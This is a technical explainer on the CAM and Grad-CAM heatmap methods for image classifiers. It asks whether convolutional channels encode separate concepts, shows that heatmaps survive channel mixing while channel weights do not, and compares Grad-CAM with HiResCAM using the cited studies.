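# Do convolutional channels encode separate visual concepts, and does Grad-CAM need them to?

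## What is a gradient-weighted heatmap, and what does it assume about channels?

Class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor Grad-CAM are methods for explaining what an image classifier does with a particular image. Given a photograph and a class, say "dog", each method produces a heatmap, a coarse grid over the photograph that is bright in the regions that counted as evidence for "dog" and dark elsewhere. Both work on convolutional neural networks, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes as still a cornerstone of computer vision alongside the newer vision transformers.

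Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced CAM, which required a particular network architecture, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues removed that requirement in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and their version became the widely used one. Birchfield teaches Grad-CAM as standard course material in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), Wall, Wang and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps for the method to sum.

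Both methods just multiply each feature map in one layer by a single number and add up the results. The usual justification is that each map shows where one visual pattern occurs in the image, so the sum shows where the evidence for the class is. This is partly true, but we need the formulas to see how much the methods depend on it.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three to a pixel. A convolutional layer processes the grid with filters, each of them a small block of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and replaces a negative result by zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the operation as

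$$A^k_{ij} = \max(w_k^\top x_{ij},\, 0)$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the patch centred on position $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$. The function that keeps positive values and zeroes the rest is the ReLU. The filter then moves to the next patch and repeats the sum with the same weights. The resulting grid of activations is a channel, or feature map. The literature also uses "unit", "filter" and "neuron" for it, sometimes all in one paper.

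A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and each filter in the next layer spans all of them. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 96 channels of 55 by 55 positions after its first layer, and into 256 channels of 6 by 6 after its last convolutional layer. The grids shrink because the network pools them, which here means keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood. As they shrink, each position depends on a larger piece of the photograph, called its receptive field.

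The head is all the layers between the chosen feature maps and the output. In older networks, it consists of fully connected layers, which give every position of every channel its own weight. The head produces one raw number per class, called the class score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation alone increases slightly. One backward pass computes the gradients for all activations. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over all positions. Lin and colleagues proposed it as a substitute for fully connected layers. In their design, the last layer had one channel per class, and each channel's mean went straight into the softmax, so training forced each channel to become a map of confidence in its class.

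### CAM: swapping two sums

Zhou and colleagues kept the pooling and gave up the one-to-one match. They took well-known networks, removed the fully connected layers, and put in a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, then global average pooling, then a single layer of weights leading to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Every class now draws on every channel. With $Z$ for the number of positions and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, the class score is

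$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The weight does not depend on position, so the two sums can change places:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. The class score is its mean, so the map divides the score among positions and leaves no remainder. (A bias term, a constant added to the score, would belong to no position; Zhou and colleagues set it to zero. They also write a plain sum where the formula above has a mean, which rescales the map and changes nothing else.)

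For example, suppose a layer has two channels on a two-by-two grid. The first has activation 4 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere, and the second has 2 in the top-right and bottom-left cells and 0 elsewhere. Each channel has a mean of 1, so with weights of 3 and −1 the class score is 2. The map has 12 in the top-left cell, −2 in the top-right and bottom-left cells, and 0 in the bottom-right cell, and its mean is also 2.

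Such a map outlines objects surprisingly well when enlarged to the size of the photograph. On the ImageNet localisation test, where a method must draw a box around the object, the best version reached a top-5 error of 37.1%, although its network was trained without boxes. AlexNet, a well-known older network trained with boxes, had reached 34.2%. Networks had to be retrained to produce these maps, and most lost one or two percentage points of classification accuracy.

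### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

A network with fully connected layers in its head has no single weight $w^c_k$ that ties a channel to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues construct one. They run the image through the network, pick a class, send the gradient of its score back to the last convolutional layer, and average the gradient over each channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

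This is the pooled-gradient weight. The heatmap is then

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right)$$

Grad-CAM does not change the network. In a network that already has the architecture CAM requires, Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor.

Suppose the two channels above now feed into a fully connected head. The first channel's gradient is 6 in the top-left cell and 2 in the other three, and the second channel's is −1 everywhere. The pooled-gradient weights are still 3 and −1, and after the ReLU only the top-left cell stays bright, at 12. But the formula multiplies the first channel's only activation by the average gradient, 3, even though the gradient in that cell is 6.

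The choice of layer and the ReLU are practical decisions. Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail. They add the ReLU because they want only features with a positive influence on the class, and they suspect that negative regions belong to other classes in the picture. In a later, longer version of the paper, they report that heatmaps get steadily worse in earlier layers and that dropping the ReLU raises the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

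### Where the premise enters

Neither formula has a term for what a channel responds to, so both can be computed whatever the grids contain. People add the premise that channels encode separate visual concepts when they explain what the sum means.

After deriving the heatmap formula in the CAM paper, Zhou and colleagues write that "we expect each unit to be activated by some visual pattern" within its receptive field. Each feature map would then show where its pattern is present, and the heatmap would be a weighted sum of these maps. They present this as intuition and credit it to two earlier studies. Later in the paper, they rank channels by their weight for a class and report that channels detecting a dog's face and body fur matter for "lakeland terrier", and channels detecting sofas, tables and fireplaces matter for "living room". From a few such cases, they infer that the network learns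 a "bag of words", with class-specific channels as the words.

Selvaraju and colleagues write that the neurons in late layers "look for semantic class-specific information in the image (say object parts)". They give no citation for that sentence, though in the passage before it they cite work on deep layers capturing higher-level content. In the longer version of the paper, they more cautiously describe the idea that neurons act as concept detectors as a hypothesis from the literature, and cite the same two works that the CAM paper relied on. They then build on the hypothesis by using the names of heavily weighted channels to explain the model's decisions in text.

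In *Grad-CAM++*, a proposed improvement on Grad-CAM, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) explicitly state the premise that each feature map "is triggered by an abstract visual pattern". They too credit earlier work, including that of Zeiler and Fergus. To motivate their weighting, they go further and imagine activations that equal 1 where the pattern is present and 0 where it is absent.

By 2026, Wall and colleagues were treating the idea as a requirement of Grad-CAM. They write that the method's formulation assumes channels with "independently meaningful visual patterns", which it combines linearly, and they see the absence of such channels in transformers as a reason not to use it there. The same idea had been an expectation in 2015 and a plain statement two years later. The wording became firmer even though the CAM papers themselves added little evidence about channels.

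Textbook wording encourages the idea that each channel encodes a separate concept. *Deep Learning*, for example, explains that a layer needs many filters because a single one "can learn to detect only one kind of feature". This is right in the sense that a filter computes one function of its input. But that function could take high values on both cat faces and car bonnets, so the filter's output need not mean one thing to a person.

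Much of the confusion about Grad-CAM comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether the method computed the heatmap correctly, meaning that the bright regions are those that raised the class score. The second is whether a reader can take a channel's weight as the importance of a concept, as the terrier example does. The third is whether channels are the right units to read, or whether dividing up the same activations another way would work better. A network's heatmaps could be correct even if its channel weights were a poor measure of concept importance and its channels were the wrong units to read.

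### Five claims in one sentence

The channel premise must include at least five assumptions to support reading the heatmap as "patterns, weighted by importance". Each of them could be false while the others hold.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A channel responds to one concept only | Strong activations on two or more unrelated things |
| One channel suffices for that concept | A combination of channels that detects the concept better than any single channel |
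| Activation at a position measures the concept's presence there | High activation where the concept is absent, or low activation where it is plainly visible |
| The channel counts equally for the class at every position | Gradients that differ from place to place within one channel |
| Channel contributions add up | Removing two channels together changes the score by more or less than the two separate changes combined |

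The first three claims relate a channel to the image, and the last two relate it to the class score. A channel that responds to both cats and cars violates the first claim, but in a CAM network its activation still counts equally at every position, and its contribution is still added to those of the other channels. Under a fully connected head, a channel that detects dog faces perfectly might raise the "terrier" score when the face is in the middle of the picture but have no effect when it is in a corner.

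The CAM papers rely on two sources for their claims about the image. In one of them, Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and looked for the patterns that activate individual channels. For each of a random selection of channels, they found the nine strongest activations in the validation images. They traced each activation back to the pixels by setting all other activations in the layer to zero and running the network's operations in reverse. They used recorded positions to undo the pooling and transposed filters to undo the convolution. The resulting pictures show corners and colour edges in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole keyboards and dogs in layer 5.

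In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), who later devised CAM, compared two networks of identical design, one trained on ImageNet objects and the other on 2.4 million pictures of places. They showed paid online workers the 60 image segments that activated each channel most strongly. The workers named a common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. To check the workers' attention, the team planted three images that did not belong.

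Both studies partly support the idea that a channel responds to only one concept. Zeiler and Fergus point to the "strong grouping within each feature map", and in one example, nine patches with little else in common all have grass in the background. In the 2014 scene study, more than three quarters of the top images fitted the theme named by the worker for about 60% of the channels in each layer. The other roughly 40% did not reach that level. In the last pooling layer of the places network, 115 of the 256 channels detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this reflects incomplete learning, or a code of textures and parts that works alongside the objects. The CAM paper summarizes this work as showing that convolutional units "act as visual concept detectors", but mentions neither figure.

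The nine or 60 strongest responses show only what a channel responds to most strongly. A heatmap sums over all activations, most of them middling, and neither study examined those. Zeiler and Fergus also relied solely on their own judgement. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, names this as a major limitation of visualisation work in general, because the interpretation is subjective and typically rests on inspection by the people who devised the method.

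No paper in this line argues that one channel is enough for a concept, and the sources they cite suggest the opposite. The places network had 15 channels for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, with each of the six tuned to a particular type of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 for dogs. Treating each type of lamp as a separate concept would save the claim, but the weight of one channel would then no longer give the importance of "lamp". Lin and colleagues had given a general reason to expect several channels per concept. A single linear filter separates cases with one flat boundary, so an ordinary network may need several filters to cover the variants of one concept. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also allow that different views of the same object may activate different feature maps. The 2014 study notes that two earlier papers, both from before CAM, had read ImageNet networks as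 holding a distributed code that spreads each object over many channels.

The claim about presence has the best direct evidence. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three test images and recorded the total activity of the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure that their back-projection had picked out. In the scene study, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger scale, using small random patches at about 5,000 positions per image to measure which pixels affect a channel's response. The network's design allows a receptive field 195 pixels wide in the last pooling layer, but the measured width averaged 72 pixels in the places network and 70 in the ImageNet one. Late channels are therefore far more local than the design requires, which supports laying their grids over a photograph. However, a 72-pixel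 field is still much wider than one grid cell, and a local response shows only that something nearby drives the channel, not that the size of the response measures how much of a named concept is there.

CAM and Grad-CAM both give a channel equal weight at every position. In a CAM network, this is exactly true by design, because only a mean and one layer of weights stand between the channel and the score. Under any other head, Grad-CAM imposes it by averaging the gradients across positions. The longer Grad-CAM paper tests this averaging indirectly. Replacing the mean of the gradients with their maximum raised the localisation error only from 59.65% to 59.96%. In the same set of tests, using absolute values of the gradients, which discards whether a channel helps or hurts the class, lowered the error to 58.19%. Since discarding the signs made the boxes slightly better, the quality of the boxes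 is a poor guide to what the weights mean.

Additivity also follows from the algebra in CAM but is an approximation in Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's weight as a "partial linearization" of the layers above the feature maps, meaning that they treat a curved function as if it were straight around one image. Their evidence that the approximation is good enough comes from tests of the finished heatmap. They masked patches of 2,510 images, measured the change in the network's score, and compared the result with each method's map. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older pixel-level method. A correlation of 0.254 is still low, and this comparison did not involve individual channels.

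## Does the heatmap itself need each channel to mean one thing?

The heatmap doesn't need each channel to mean one thing, at least in a network that ends in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. In such a network, the Grad-CAM heatmap at the last convolutional layer divides the class score exactly among the positions of the grid, and the proof doesn't depend on what any channel responds to. If someone replaced the channels with mixtures of one another and adjusted the linear layer to match, the heatmap would stay the same, although the channel weights would change, sometimes drastically.

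This kind of head is common. Draelos and Carin (2020) give the widely used image classifier families ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) add Swin transformers, which also average their final features over positions before classifying.

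### An exact split of the score

The class score in such a network is the weighted sum of the channels' means, plus a bias $b^c$. Raise one activation in channel $k$ by a small amount, and the channel's mean rises by that amount divided by $Z$. The score changes by $w^c_k$ times the rise in the mean. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

at every position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid, but the average of $Z$ equal numbers is that same number, so $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k / Z$. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's weighted sum is then

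$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} M^c_{ij}$$

which is the class activation map divided by the number of positions. The constant disappears when software rescales the map for display. Selvaraju and colleagues give a version of this proof in their longer paper. Draelos and Carin extend it to their own method, HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of by an average. Since all gradients within a channel are equal here, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map.

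The values of this map add up to $y^c - b^c$, the class score minus its bias. In the earlier CAM example, 12, −2, −2 and 0 become 3, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, which add up to the score of 2.

The proof uses only the last two of the five claims in the channel premise, equal weight at every position and additivity, and both hold here by design. Even an untrained network with random filters would produce a heatmap that adds up exactly to its score, so this exact match is not evidence that a network has learned concepts.

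The proof requires the feature maps to feed directly into the pooling layer. If a ReLU comes between them, the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ where the activation is positive and zero elsewhere, and the average blends the two. The split is also inexact for heads whose gradients vary by position for other reasons. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that with such heads, Grad-CAM can even highlight parts of the image that the network cannot see.

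### Mixing the channels

Take the activations of all $K$ channels at one position and stack them into a vector $a_{ij}$. Do the same with the gradients to get $g_{ij}$. Now pick any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $R$ and replace the activations at every position with

$$a'_{ij} = R\,a_{ij}$$

Each new channel is a weighted combination of the old ones. Because $R$ is invertible, this is a change of basis that loses no information. If the head first multiplies by $R^{-1}$, every image gets the same score as before.

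By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the new channels are

$$g'_{ij} = R^{-\top} g_{ij}$$

where $R^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $R$, transposed. The matrix is the same at every position, so the averaged gradients change in the same way, and the new vector of weights is $\alpha' = R^{-\top}\alpha$. The heatmap value at each position is the product of weights and activations:

$$\alpha'^{\top} a'_{ij} = \alpha^{\top} R^{-1} R\, a_{ij} = \alpha^{\top} a_{ij}$$

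The two matrices cancel, and the map is unchanged at every position, before and after the ReLU. None of these steps requires a linear head, so the Grad-CAM map stays the same under any mixing of channels, even in networks where it highlights the wrong places. When the head is just pooling and one linear layer, the map is also exact.

The weights do change with the choice of $R$. An invertible matrix can turn any list of weights into any other, as long as each list has at least one nonzero weight. One choice of $R$ spreads the weight for "cat" equally over all channels. Another makes the weighted sum for "cat" the first channel, with a weight of 1, and gives every other channel a weight of 0, so the heatmap is just the first channel. Lin and colleagues built something close to this when they gave their network's last layer one channel per class.

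Even without mixing, the ranking of channels by weight is partly arbitrary. Multiplying one filter's weights and bias by ten and dividing the channel's weight in the next layer by ten leaves the output of a plain ReLU network unchanged, but lowers the channel's rank. Multiplying each weight by the channel's mean activation removes this effect, because the factors of ten cancel, but it does not help once channels are mixed.

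This algebra is standard. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a paper on how to find meaningful directions in activations, applies the same transformation, multiplying activations by $R$ and the next layer's weights by $R^{-1}$. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) includes the general rule that vectors and gradients transform in opposite ways, so that their product stays fixed.

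In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) insert a "virtual layer" into a trained network. The layer rotates the activations into new directions and immediately rotates them back, so the network's decisions stay the same but the new directions can be inspected. In one photograph, they split the evidence for "basketball" into four parts, which they interpret as the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Under some assumptions about the attribution method, the four resulting heatmaps add up to the original one, pixel by pixel.

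The closest result for CAM itself comes from Vielhaben and colleagues, who split the activation vector at each position into parts that lie in different subspaces. A subspace is all the combinations of a chosen set of directions. Multiplying each part by the class weights gives one heatmap per subspace. If the subspaces together cover the whole space, these heatmaps add up to the class activation map, and the class score minus its bias also splits into one contribution per subspace. Equating each concept with one channel is the most constrained of the four options they consider. The others allow perpendicular directions, arbitrary directions, and subspaces of several dimensions.

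Vielhaben and colleagues illustrate the split with a ResNet-50 that classified a photograph as a police van. The subspaces seemed to correspond to features such as windows and livery, blue lights, a building and tyres, with a remainder that covered mainly background. Only the remainder counted against "police van". A split by single channels would have added up just as exactly, so the exact sum doesn't show which split is better. To compare ways of splitting, they ran a separate experiment in which they painted over the image regions of one concept after another and recorded how fast accuracy fell.

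To get the contributions in a new basis, the activations and gradients have to be transformed separately and then multiplied. Mixing the old contributions gives wrong answers. *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap* (2026), a study of networks that estimate age from brain scans, makes this point for integrated gradients, a related method. There, the activations are differences from a reference scan. Individual contributions change with the basis, but the total for a group of directions depends only on the space they span.

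*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) offers a reason to care about bases that the network does not use. Under its principle of implementation invariance, two networks that compute the same function should receive identical attributions, because otherwise the attributions may reflect unimportant details of the implementation. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, sets a similar requirement for measurements of hidden activations. Anything read as a property of the model's function must not change when the hidden coordinates change and the function stays the same. The heatmap meets this requirement for changes of basis, but the weight of a single channel does not.

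Karasan's experiments apply a procedure for counting the significant dimensions in a set of activations to language models. In one control, changing the coordinates altered the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the models' outputs had not changed. The procedure is unrelated to heatmaps, but the result shows how unreliable a basis-dependent quantity can be in real models.

The ReLU before the pooling layer acts on one channel at a time, so it distinguishes the original channels from other bases, and training may leave them more meaningful than random mixtures. The heatmap does not depend on this difference, because the head comes after that ReLU and works only with weighted sums.

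### A face and a wheel

Suppose the last layer has two channels on a two-by-two grid. The photograph shows a cat's face in one cell, a car wheel in another, and nothing of interest in the remaining two. Channel 1 has an activation of 1 on the face and the wheel, and channel 2 has an activation of 1 on the wheel only. The weights for "cat" are 1 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, and the bias is zero.

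We can rewrite the layer with a new face channel, equal to channel 1 minus channel 2, and a new wheel channel, equal to channel 2. Channel 1 equals face plus wheel, so the old weighted sum, channel 1 minus channel 2, becomes face plus wheel minus wheel. The new weights are therefore 1 for the face channel and 0 for the wheel channel.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Map with weights 1, −1 | Face channel | Wheel channel | Map with weights 1, 0 |
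|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other two cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The class score is 0.25 in both versions, and the map correctly assigns all of it to the face. If the wheel disappeared from the photograph, channels 1 and 2 would both lose their activation in the wheel's cell, and the score would still be 0.25.

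Wheels make no difference to this network's "cat" score, because in the original weights the channel for faces and wheels counts in favour of "cat" and the wheel channel counts against it just as strongly. But someone who looked up what each channel responds to and then read those weights would naturally conclude that the network treats wheels as evidence against cats.

Channel 1's weight is hard to interpret because the channel is polysemantic. Channel 2 is a perfect wheel detector in both versions and would pass any test of whether a channel matches a concept. Its weight still changes from −1 to 0 between the versions, because a channel's weight depends on what the other channels carry. The −1 correctly describes how the score would change if channel 2 rose while channel 1 stayed fixed, but adding a wheel to a photograph raises both channels.

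*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) reports a similar cancellation in four real convolutional networks. Shu traces each deep channel's activations back to the pixels, with small trained corrections along the way, to get one picture per channel. Each picture retains the whole scene. For photographs of birds and pets with known outlines, Shu then adds up the pictures using the classifier's weights for the predicted class. The sum over positively weighted channels contains both animal and background, and so does the sum over negatively weighted ones. Adding the two sums cancels much of the background, and what remains is concentrated on the animal.

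This fits the example well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Shu trained the corrections to reproduce the entire photograph, which could itself put the whole scene into every channel's picture. In a control, adding a mild penalty that favoured sparse pictures made them more concentrated, and the photograph was still reproduced about as well. Some of the shared background and its cancellation may therefore come from the method.

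If clean and mixed channels can yield the same heatmap, tests of the heatmap cannot show which kind a network has. The localisation errors and masking experiments of Selvaraju and colleagues would have come out the same in any other basis, so they are not evidence for or against the idea that channels detect concepts. The same reasoning weakens one of Wall and colleagues' objections to using Grad-CAM on transformers, because a lack of independently meaningful channels would not by itself spoil the heatmap. The form of the head and whether each position in the final layer still corresponds to a place in the image matter more.

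### What an exact map leaves out

The map reduces all the activations at a position (1,024 in the networks that Zhou and colleagues built for CAM) to one number. Many different combinations give the same result. For example, with weights of 1 and −1, activations of 1 and 0 give a map value of 1, and so do activations of 3 and 2. A bright patch on a dog's head could reflect its ears, its fur or a collar, and the map alone doesn't show which.

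A correct heatmap also doesn't have to cover the object. Draelos and Carin point out that if a model recognises trains by their tracks, the heatmap should highlight the tracks. They argue that comparing heatmaps with object outlines cannot show whether an explanation method is correct, because an accurate heatmap will score poorly when the model relies on the wrong features.

The split is also exact only for positions on the grid, which are not the same as places in the photograph. Pooling ignores the order of the cells, so a network that shuffled them just before pooling would give every image the same score. Its heatmap would be scrambled but would still add up exactly. Real convolutional networks don't shuffle the cells, and each cell mostly reflects the part of the photograph around it. That link comes from the convolutional layers, and the heatmap's exact sum is not evidence for it.

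Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes more information. In the earlier CAM example, it leaves only the 12, which raises the map's mean from 2 to 3, so the mean no longer equals the score. If both values of −2 were −30, the score would fall to −12, but the displayed heatmap would be the same. A class can therefore have a very negative score and still get a bright heatmap. To show the negative evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients before computing the map, which then highlights the regions whose removal would increase the network's confidence in the class.

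The map also depends on what counts as zero activation, which a change of basis leaves unchanged. Suppose we add 1 to channel 1 of the cat network in every cell and lower the bias by 1 to compensate. The score is still 0.25, but the map now has 2 at the face and 1 everywhere else, including the wheel, because part of the score has moved from the bias into the map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates the same effect with pixels, using two networks that give identical answers on handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Multiplying gradients by inputs produced different heatmaps for the two networks, while the gradients alone produced identical ones. Channels that have passed through a ReLU have a natural zero, the value at which the filter found nothing above its threshold. The choice of zero is less obvious when there is no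 ReLU before the pooling layer.

Finally, the map explains one class's score, but the network's decision depends on how the scores of different classes compare. Softmax probabilities do not change when every class score rises by the same amount. In the cat network, adding 1 to the weight of channel 2 for every class raises all scores equally, but it changes the weights for "cat" to 1 and 0. The map then has a value of 1 at both the face and the wheel, even though the wheel favours "cat" over other classes no more than it did before. Subtracting one class's map from another's before any ReLU removes this ambiguity, because whatever was added to both cancels out.

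## What is lost when a channel's gradients are averaged over the image?

Grad-CAM multiplies every activation in a channel by the same number, so it discards any variation across the image in how that channel affects the class score. Networks that use global average pooling before the classifier have no such variation, so the averaging loses nothing. In other networks, Grad-CAM can highlight regions that lowered the class score or that the network never used, and it can understate the regions that mattered most.

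### The error at one position

Let $g^k_{ij}$ be the local gradient, meaning the gradient of the class score with respect to channel $k$'s activation at position $(i,j)$. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient and adding up the channels gives $\sum_k g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$. Grad-CAM uses the mean gradient $\alpha^c_k$ in place of $g^k_{ij}$. Before the ReLU, its map therefore differs from the local products by

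$$E_{ij} = \sum_k \left(\alpha^c_k - g^k_{ij}\right) A^k_{ij}$$

If a channel's gradient is the same at every position, it equals its own mean and the bracketed term is zero. The gradient is uniform in this way for any head that begins with global average pooling, even if several nonlinear layers follow, because those layers receive only the mean, to which every position contributes equally. The total error can also be zero if the errors of different channels happen to cancel.

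The smallest example has one channel and two positions. Both activations are 1, and the head multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −1, so the positions contribute 3 and −1 to a class score of 2. Grad-CAM weights the channel by the mean of the gradients 3 and −1, which is 1, so its map is 1 at both positions. The map shows both positions as equally strong evidence for the class, although the second lowered the score. The final ReLU doesn't correct this, because the second position's value is already positive after the averaging.

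The total is still right in this example, since 1 and 1 also add up to 2. That isn't true in general. Adding up the errors over all $Z$ positions gives

$$\sum_{i,j} E_{ij} = -Z \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}\left(g^k, A^k\right)$$

where the covariance measures whether a channel's gradient and activation rise and fall together across the grid. In the earlier example of a fully connected head, the first channel's gradient in its only active cell was twice the mean, so Grad-CAM gave that cell 12 from this channel instead of 24. A channel that is active mainly where the head weights it most heavily gets too little credit.

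### Channels with two meanings

If a channel is polysemantic, its weights could be more likely to change sign across the image. Suppose a channel responds to both cats' faces and car wheels, and the head uses it to score "cat". If wheels mostly appear near the bottom of photographs and faces higher up, training can reduce mistakes by giving the channel positive weights in the upper rows and negative ones in the lower rows. The weights would be less likely to change sign if the channel responded only to faces.

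This argument works only if the head has no easier way to tell faces from wheels. In the cat network of the previous section, a second channel carried the wheels alone, so the head could subtract them with the same two weights at every position. More generally, a change of basis leaves $E_{ij}$ unchanged for the same reason it leaves the heatmap unchanged, so rewriting clean channels as mixtures can't create an error. The risk arises when a layer has too few channels to keep its concepts apart and the head must rely on position or nonlinear steps instead.

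All of this is inference, because the experiments below measure the error without sorting channels by what they respond to. The gradient of a channel with a single meaning can also change sign across the image. For example, blue may be evidence for "airplane" at the top of a photograph and for "boat" at the bottom.

### HiResCAM keeps the local gradients

Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM to remove this error. It simply skips the averaging:

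$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

They prove that the map is exact when the head is one fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every position of every channel, so the class score is

$$y^c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{k,ij} A^k_{ij} + b^c$$

The gradient with respect to each activation is its weight $w^c_{k,ij}$. At each position, HiResCAM multiplies each channel's activation by its weight and sums the results. The sum of these values over the whole grid, plus the bias, is the network's score. Grad-CAM instead uses the average of each channel's weights, which the network does not use to compute the score.

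To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin needed networks without a pooling head. They kept the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 and replaced the pooling with a 512-channel convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. They trained both networks on 7,087 photographs from an extended version of PASCAL VOC 2012 and tested them on 1,449 others. The dataset includes hand-drawn outlines of objects from 20 classes.

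Draelos and Carin then computed the L2 distance between each Grad-CAM map and the true contributions, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. The mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes on the ResNet, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes on the DenseNet. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, but this follows from the proof and is not an experimental finding. They give no distance for a random or uniform map, so it's hard to say how large an error a distance of 3 is. The results do show that the error occurs in trained networks and is much larger for some classes than for others.

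They also asked 42 paid online workers to compare the two methods' heatmaps for 250 image-class pairs, all from the ResNet. The workers saw the maps side by side without knowing which method had made which. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, giving 3,750 judgements. Workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and smoother or rounder for all 20. For dogs, 71% of answers called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% called HiResCAM's bigger. For potted plants, 22% called Grad-CAM's bigger and 68% called HiResCAM's bigger.

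The workers also found Grad-CAM more focused on the named object for 18 of the 20 classes. In these networks, HiResCAM provably matches the computation, so the workers preferred the less accurate explanation. A map can therefore look well centred on the object and still be inaccurate.

### Better outlines from a less faithful map

Grad-CAM also did slightly better than HiResCAM when Draelos and Carin compared the maps with the objects' outlines. They turned each heatmap into a region by keeping everything above a threshold, chosen separately for each method, class and network to give the best result. They scored the region by IoU, the area it shares with the outlined object divided by the total area the two cover. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, the scores were 29.4% and 28.9%.

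Their explanation is that classifiers often rely on small, distinctive parts of an object, while the outline covers all of it. Averaging spreads the highlight beyond the parts the network used, and some of the added area happens to lie on the object. In a step-by-step example from the ResNet, averaging gave more emphasis to certain feature maps that covered more of the object, which is consistent with this explanation.

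Their class-by-class results show how little overlap has to do with faithfulness. These are the four classes with the largest Grad-CAM errors on the ResNet and the four with the smallest:

| Class | Grad-CAM's distance from the true contributions | Grad-CAM IoU | HiResCAM IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 3.03 | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Bird | 2.69 | 29.4% | 30.9% |
| Dog | 2.57 | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Cat | 2.34 | 42.5% | 41.0% |
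| Chair | 0.74 | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| TV monitor | 0.71 | 38.4% | 33.4% |
| Potted plant | 0.64 | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| Sofa | 0.63 | 36.3% | 28.3% |

The two methods overlapped with the objects about equally well in the classes where Grad-CAM's error was largest, and Grad-CAM's clearest advantages came in classes where its error was small. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the IoU scores alone where the maps were wrong.

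Overlap can still be informative about the classifier if the map is known to be exact. Draelos and Carin read the low IoU of their HiResCAM maps as a sign that the networks partly relied on backgrounds and accompanying objects. Maps that fall outside the expected region are often useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps fell on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors, the retrained network did better on a balanced test set. The network had a fully connected head, so its Grad-CAM maps were not guaranteed to be exact, but they still led the team to a real fault.

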